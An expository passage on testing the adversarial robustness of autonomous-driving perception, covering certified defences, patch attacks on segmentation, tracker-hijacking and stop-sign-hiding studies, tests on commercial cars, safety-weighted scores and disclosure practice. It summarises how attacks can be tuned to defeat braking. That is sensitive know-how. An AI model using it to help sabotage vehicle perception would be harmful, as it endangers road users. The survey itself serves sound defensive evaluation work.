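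Detectors also return boxes in varying numbers and order, so the median of "the first box" might mix a car's box with a dog's. Chiang and colleagues sort the boxes by position or confidence and group them by class or by location in a 3-by-3 grid. When boxes are grouped by class, a dog detected in only some of the noisy copies doesn't change the order of the car boxes. They treat missing boxes as infinite values, so a box that disappears too often can't get a certificate.

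This method covers the whole detector, including non-maximum suppression, and needs no retraining. It has been applied to YOLOv3, Mask R-CNN and Faster R-CNN on MS-COCO. But it shares a weakness with the simple count of pixels. It certifies each coordinate separately, while the worst combination of edges may require four different perturbations.

Progress since then has been slow. *LipSSD* (2026) describes formal verification of detectors as limited in scope and not yet applicable to large models. It also describes median smoothing as hard to use where the detector must respond quickly. Its own method limits a detector's Lipschitz constant to make the detector more robust, but does not certify the detector's boxes.

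### Certificates against patches

A patch attack may change the pixels in one small area as much as it likes but can't touch the rest. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, proposed the first certified defence against patches, for classifiers. *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (2022) offers two kinds of guarantee for segmentation, with examples in which a patch covers 1% of the image:

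- **Certified recovery** guarantees that a pixel keeps its label. The method segments several versions of the image and takes a vote. If a patch can influence at most two of five votes, a pixel on which all five agree will keep a majority.
- **Certified detection** guarantees that the attack can't change the pixel's label without being noticed. This requires only one vote that the patch can't influence, because a successful attack then causes a disagreement.

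A system that relies on certified detection still needs a safe response to the alarm, since it doesn't get the correct label back.

For object detectors, the certified defences DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker address patches that hide objects, but their guarantees don't cover false boxes. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, ObjectSeeker lost relatively little performance as the number of patches rose from one to three. But it requires the number and size of the patches in advance, and its computation grows exponentially with their number because it tries all their possible locations.

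### How far apart the two bounds are

Segmentation certificates usually cover perturbations up to a given Euclidean length, while most attacks limit the change to each colour value. In an image with $d$ colour values, changing every value by $\varepsilon$ gives a perturbation of length $\varepsilon\sqrt d$. A full-size Cityscapes image has about 6.3 million values, so this length is about $2{,}508\varepsilon$.

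| Limit | Greatest total length |
|---|---|
| SegCertify on Cityscapes | 0.17 to 0.82 |
| 0.25/255 per colour value | 2.5 |
| 4/255 per colour value | 39 |
| 8/255 per colour value | 79 |

Even the largest of these certified radii is much smaller than the ℓ2 length of an attack that changes each value by only 0.25/255. A radius of 0.17 allows a change of 1/255 to about 1,900 of the 6.3 million values. An ℓ2 limit of 0.82 also allows a much larger change to a single value, up to 209/255, so a tester can't subtract a certified accuracy from an accuracy under attack. *Position* (2025) argues more generally that certified robustness doesn't yet make a model secure.

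The adversarially trained UPerNets don't seem to have a useful certificate at the radii used to attack them. For the PASCAL VOC model at 8/255, the tests establish only that the robust accuracy is between 0 and about 72%. Smoothing the model would give a certificate at small ℓ2 radii, but it would apply to the smoothed model, not the original.

Massena and colleagues measured both bounds on the same network and threat. They attacked 500 small pictures of cats and dogs with three attacks, ALMA, ASMA and PDPGD, kept the worst result for each image, and plotted the accuracy under attack next to the certified accuracy at the same ℓ2 limits. The bounds were close at small limits and moved apart as the limit grew. Their two main explanations are that the certificate allows changes to the scores that no real image could produce and that the attacks may have missed the worst case.

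Weak attacks may explain much of the gap. PDPGD contributed almost nothing to the ten-attack ensemble on segmentation models, although those tests used a per-value limit. None of the three attacks was APGD with a loss designed for segmentation. For the "person" class on Cityscapes, the only upper bound is the score without an attack, so at a limit of 0.1 the worst-case IoU could be anywhere from 3.8% to 47.4%. Attacking this network using the losses from SEA and an ℓ2 limit would show how much of that range is due to a loose certificate.

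## Relating test scores to a vehicle's perception system

In a car, a segmentation model or object detector usually passes its output to a tracker, which links detections across frames. A planner then chooses a path and a speed, and a controller steers and brakes. An error in the model's output can disappear at any of these stages or end in a crash. A low score under a joint attack therefore shows that the model is vulnerable, but not how often the vehicle would do something dangerous.

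### Whole-image attacks and real attackers

The main argument for testing with whole-image attacks is that they don't depend on what attackers can do today, so researchers may find a weakness before anyone has a practical way to exploit it. The attacks are also easy to repeat, which lets researchers compare many models on the same images. A road test is much harder to run. For *Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues needed a street corner without traffic and a large, high-resolution poster, and they had no control over the weather.

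Critics object that an attacker at the roadside can't edit every pixel of a camera image. *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) points out that noise computed for one image stops working when the angle or the light changes. An attacker inside the car's computer could edit the camera feed, but Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues argue in *On the Real-World Adversarial Robustness of Real-Time Semantic Segmentation Models* (2022) that such an attacker would have more effective ways to do harm. Critics also say that many errors don't affect driving. For example, a car that mistakes part of the sky for a building will probably drive on as before.

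Whole-image attacks miss some threats because they search for the worst case only within their own perturbation limit. A printed patch changes few pixels but can change them completely. The smallest patch that Nesti and colleagues tested covers 2.1% of a Cityscapes image. If it changes each colour value it covers by half the full range, the perturbation has an L2 norm of about 184, compared with at most 79 for a whole-image attack at 8/255. A model that withstands the whole-image attack may therefore still fail against a printed patch, so patches need their own tests or certificates.

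### Patches against segmentation models

Nesti and colleagues tested patches on Cityscapes photographs, in the driving simulator CARLA and on a real street. They optimised most patches over random positions, sizes and noise to keep them working as the view changed. In CARLA, they also used the billboard's exact position. The table gives mIoU in percent, first with a random patch and then with an optimised one. The last column averages results over three simulated scenes, with patches optimised for each.

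| Network | Cityscapes, 150 × 300 pixels | Cityscapes, 300 × 600 pixels | Simulated billboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICNet | 70 → 58 | 60 → 38 | 59 → 56 |
| BiSeNet | 63 → 45 | 54 → 19 | 50 → 45 |
| DDRNet | 73 → 65 | 65 → 45 | 59 → 51 |

All three networks are fast enough for real-time use. PSPNet, which is slower, fell from 67% to 1% with the large patch.

Patches optimised for one fixed position did the most damage on Cityscapes and the least in the simulator. The large version cut DDRNet's mIoU on Cityscapes to 9%, but on the simulated billboards these patches lowered no network's mIoU by more than two points. This supports the critics, since the strongest digital attack did almost no damage once the camera could move.

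On the street, a printed poster changed the labels around it but not in distant parts of the image. Nesti and colleagues concluded that the practical relevance of such attacks is questionable, but their street test was much less demanding than their simulated one. The poster measured 1 by 2 metres, and the simulated billboards 3.75 by 7.5 metres, about 14 times the area. The group tested only one network outdoors and could not use the attack that had worked best in the simulator. *Adversarial Manhole* (2024) reports effective attacks in simulated driving using patches on the road itself that look like manhole covers.

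Rossolini and colleagues found that two patches often do more damage than one patch of the same total area. Two medium-sized patches brought ICNet's mIoU on Cityscapes down to 21%, compared with 43% for a single large one. They also tried to make one class disappear from a model's output. Patches optimised for a single image cut DDRNet's IoU for pedestrians from 65% to 26%, but patches that had to work on every image cut it only from 89% to 88%. Testing only the pedestrian attack would have missed that the same kind of universal patch made DDRNet label most of the road as pavement, which cut the road's IoU from 98% to 12%.

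The damage stayed mostly near the patch, which is only partly reassuring because an attacker can choose where to put a poster. A poster beside a pedestrian crossing can be dangerous even if it affects only the area around it.

### How tracking changes the result

A tracker corrects many of a detector's brief errors. It typically starts a track only after the detector has found an object in several frames in a row, and deletes the track only after the object has been missing for a larger number of frames. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu et al., 2019) describes recommended settings of 6 frames to start a track and 60 to delete it, for a camera that records 30 frames per second. With these settings, an attacker must hide a stop sign from the detector for two seconds to erase it from the tracker.

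Jia and colleagues express this as a success rate of over 98% per frame, since even 59 hidden frames out of 60 are not enough. If each frame were an independent attempt with success rate $p$, the chance of hiding the object in 60 frames in a row would be $p^{60}$:

| Success per frame | Chance of 60 successes in a row |
|---|---|
| 98% | 30% |
| 99% | 55% |
| 99.9% | 94% |

Real frames are not independent. A patch that works at 30 metres will probably still work one frame later, so long runs of missed detections are more likely than this calculation suggests. A tester can't work out how long those runs are from the average success rate alone.

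The attacker can also exploit the tracker. Jia and colleagues designed an attack that replaces an object's box with one shifted to the side. The tracker treats the shift as real motion and predicts the object will keep moving that way. When the attack stops, the real object may be too far from the predicted position to rejoin its track. On average, the attack had to fool the detector in only two or three consecutive frames. With three frames, it succeeded almost every time, while erasing the box succeeded in at most 25% of cases.

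Three frames are 1% of a ten-second video at 30 frames per second, so a detector could be correct in 99% of frames and still cause a tracking failure. A high frame-by-frame score therefore doesn't prove that a system is safe.

The consequences for driving are less certain, because the group digitally edited 20 hand-picked video clips and did not connect the tracker to a planner. In one scenario, a parked car seems to move into the lane, and the false track can last two seconds, which might trigger an emergency stop. In the other, the car in front seems to leave the lane, and the tracker picks up the real car again after 0.2 seconds. That delay may be too short to cause a crash, since a vehicle at 30 mph travels less than 3 metres in that time.

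### From missed stop signs to traffic violations

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) traced the effect of detection errors through to braking. They filmed printed stop signs at distances from 45 to 4 metres and measured how often each of four detectors found them. They then ran a simulator in which a tracker, a planner and a controller drove the car, and hid the sign as often as each detector had missed it.

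Five published attacks hid the stop sign in 5% to 71% of cases, averaged over the distances, but none made the car run the sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph. They mostly hid the sign while the car was still too far away for it to matter. Under one attack, for example, YOLOv3 still detected the sign in 90.4% of frames at 15 to 20 metres. A car at 30 mph needs about 15 metres to stop, so the tracker had found the sign in time to brake.

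The 71% also overstates the attack's effect. The detector, YOLOv2, never found an ordinary stop sign beyond 20 metres, and the calculation counted every miss at those distances as a success for the attack. By the same calculation, a sign with no patch would score 66%.

Wang and colleagues then redesigned three of the attacks to concentrate on the distances at which a missed sign affects braking. The table shows each result before and after this change. The last column uses the highest speed at which they tested the redesigned attack.

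| Detector | Sign hidden, all distances | Sign hidden, critical distances | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 71.2% → 87.8% | 33.1% → 84.6% | 0% → 100% (25 mph) |
| YOLOv3 | 53.3% → 70.4% | 33.8% → 65.6% | 0% → 100% (30 mph) |
| YOLOv5 | 41.0% → 62.3% | 26.6% → 57.4% | 0% → 100% (35 mph) |

An attack's average success rate over all distances is a poor guide to what the car will do. The attack that hid the sign from YOLOv5 in 62.3% of cases made the car run the sign every time at 35 mph, while the original attack on YOLOv2 had a higher average but caused no violations. At 25 mph, the redesigned attacks caused violations in only 40% of runs on YOLOv3 and 10% on YOLOv5.

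The finding that the original attacks were harmless depends on the car's settings. A car braking from speed $v$ with deceleration $a$ stops in a distance of $v^2/(2a)$. At 35 mph this is about 20 metres with hard braking at 6 m/s² and 36 metres with gentle braking at 3.4 m/s². The original attack on YOLOv5 rarely hid the sign at 20 metres but nearly always hid it beyond 30. It caused no violations with hard braking, but with gentle braking it caused them in 20% of runs with one common tracker setting and in 50% with another.

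The simulation may also have understated the attacks' strength. Its detector missed the sign at random, independently in each frame. If real misses come in longer runs, the tracker would lose the sign more often than it did in the simulation.

The result does not extend to all objects either. Wang and colleagues also tested an older attack that prints a pattern on a pedestrian's T-shirt. Without any redesign, the attack caused collisions in 47% of runs on average, and in 60% to 100% of runs at 35 mph, depending on the detector.

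### Tests on commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed that altered signs could consistently fool a commercial car's sign recognition. In a broader study, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) found that such success is rare. They tested four car models from 2023 and 2024 with stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs. They reproduced three published attacks, computed the patches on two public detectors and drove towards each sign three times.

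The patches had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations of attack, public detector, car and sign. In the other two, the same car missed the stop sign on all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers when patches were transferred between research models.

Part of the explanation may be that three of the four cars stored a sign once they had detected it. When the group showed a sign for one second and then hid it for a minute, these cars still reacted to it as they drove past. Hiding a sign from such a car requires success at every moment when the car might detect it, while a fake sign has to succeed only once. With five independent moments and a success rate of 50% at each, the chances are

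$$0.5^5 \approx 3\% \quad \text{for hiding a sign}, \qquad 1-0.5^5 \approx 97\% \quad \text{for a fake one}.$$

A tester who reported only the 50% figure would be badly wrong about both. When the group rescored earlier hiding attacks this way, some success rates fell from 50–90% to 6.6% or less, even for attackers with full access to the model. For cars with such a memory, fabrication attacks deserve at least as much attention as vanishing attacks.

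Storing signs doesn't explain the whole pattern, though, because the one car that didn't store them resisted every attack, and the car that failed did store them. The patches may have transferred poorly to unfamiliar models. The test's low speed also limits what it shows about safety, since driving at 5 mph gave the cars much more time to detect each sign than they would have in traffic. Three failed attempts are also weak evidence about any single combination, because an attack that works 63% of the time would fail three times in a row in about 5% of cases.

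### Other sensors and end-to-end driving

A lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, doesn't respond to a printed colour pattern the way a camera does. Combining the two sensors should therefore help against posters, but not necessarily against objects with an unusual shape. In 2021 Cao and colleagues designed 3D-printable objects that went undetected by both camera and lidar, and in simulation these objects caused an industry-grade driving system to crash. A test of a combined system should let the attacker alter the input to both sensors, but only in ways a real object could.

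End-to-end models, which compute a path directly from sensor data, may not produce a separate list of objects for a tracker to check, so the results above on tracking and stored signs may not apply to them. Attacks on these models are easier to define, because the tester can maximise the change in the planned path instead of adding up errors over pixels. A convincing test would be closed-loop, meaning that the car's movements determine its next camera images. If an attack pushes the car slightly to the left, the next image is different, and the car may recover or drift further.

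### Scores weighted by safety

Ordinary scores such as mIoU ignore where in the image an error occurs. Suppose an image has 6,000 road pixels, 3,800 building pixels and two pedestrians of 100 pixels each. Both pedestrians are surrounded by road, but one is in the car's lane and the other is behind a barrier. One attack makes the model label the first pedestrian as road, and another does the same to the second. Either attack leaves IoU at 98.4% for road, 100% for buildings and 50% for pedestrians, so mIoU falls from 100% to 82.8% in both cases, even though only the first attack is likely to cause a collision.

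A weighted score can separate the two cases. If $s_o$ is 1 when the model still detects object $o$ under attack and 0 when it doesn't, and $w_o$ is the object's importance, the score is

$$\frac{\sum_o w_o\, s_o}{\sum_o w_o}.$$

With a weight of 10 for the pedestrian in the lane and 1 for the other, the first attack leaves a score of 9% and the second leaves 91%. The attack's loss should use the same weights. An attack that treats all pixels equally may use its perturbation on unimportant parts of the scene, and the weighted score would then overstate the model's robustness.

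The weights can depend on distance, but the nearest objects aren't always the most important. Detecting a stop sign matters most just beyond the stopping distance, because a closer car can't stop in time and a car much farther away will have other chances to detect the sign. For a pedestrian, late detection still helps, because braking with deceleration $a$ over a distance $d$ reduces the speed from $v$ to $\sqrt{v^2-2ad}$. If a car travelling at 35 mph starts braking hard 15 metres from a pedestrian, it hits them at about 18 mph. Testers should report results by distance as well as by size, because distant objects look small and the models in earlier tests lost small objects more easily than large ones.

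The tester can also run the planner on both the normal and the attacked output and measure how much the planned path or braking changes. This accounts for false objects, which the weighted score above ignores. However, the result depends on the planner, and a cautious planner can hide a weakness in the model that a later software update exposes. The tester should therefore publish the unweighted score too, and choose the weights before seeing the results.

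### Standards and regulations

Vehicle rules require manufacturers to manage the risk of attacks but largely let them choose the tests. UN Regulation No. 155, on vehicle cybersecurity, requires a risk assessment for each type of vehicle and enough testing to show that the security measures work. Under the engineering standard ISO/SAE 21434, manufacturers rate threats by their impact and by how feasible the attack is. An attack that needs control of the camera feed would normally rate as less feasible than one that uses a poster anyone can print.

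The safety standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a fault in the system, such as a camera dazzled by low sun, but it excludes deliberate attacks. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers unsafe vehicle behaviour caused by errors in AI components.

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act explicitly requires high-risk AI systems to include measures against adversarial examples where appropriate. The article doesn't apply directly to AI in vehicles covered by the EU's type-approval rules, but the European Commission must take its requirements into account when writing further rules for those vehicles.

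None of these texts requires a specific radius, attack or minimum score. A manufacturer can comply with them without measuring mIoU under attack, and high robust accuracy doesn't demonstrate compliance.

### What to disclose

Published results are often hard to compare. Nguyen and colleagues found that studies of attacks on detectors differ in their models, data, scores, targets and limits on the attacker, and that the code for many attacks isn't public. The following details would let others judge a result:

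| Subject | Details |
|---|---|
| Attacker | Access to the model; what the attacker can change; radius and norm, or patch size |
| Target | Outputs under attack; whether the others had to stay the same |
| Search | Losses, optimiser, step size, number of steps and restarts; how the tester chose the worst result |
| Checks for a weak attack | Scores with more steps and larger radii; transfer attacks; attacks adapted to the defence |
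| Score | Exact formula; treatment of background pixels or overlap threshold; the same score without an attack |
| Breakdown | Results by class, object size and distance |
| Rest of the system | Sensors, frame rate, tracker settings, speed and braking; whether the test was closed-loop |
| Physical trials | Size of the printed object, distances, lighting and number of runs, including failed ones |

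The score without an attack also matters for success rates, since YOLOv2 missed the stop sign at long range even when there was no attack. The number of runs matters most when the attack never succeeds. An attack that fails in all ten runs could still have a true success rate as high as 26% (at 95% confidence).

Testers should also publish their code and model weights where they can. Wang and colleagues had to rebuild all three attacks for their tests on commercial cars because none had public code. One of their versions succeeded 84.5% of the time in a set-up where the original paper had reported 60.5%. Testers can be justified in withholding some details for security, and the group agreed with the manufacturers not to reveal which car had failed.

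Releasing the attacked images also helps with digital tests, because anyone with the model can confirm a successful attack in minutes, without the attack code.
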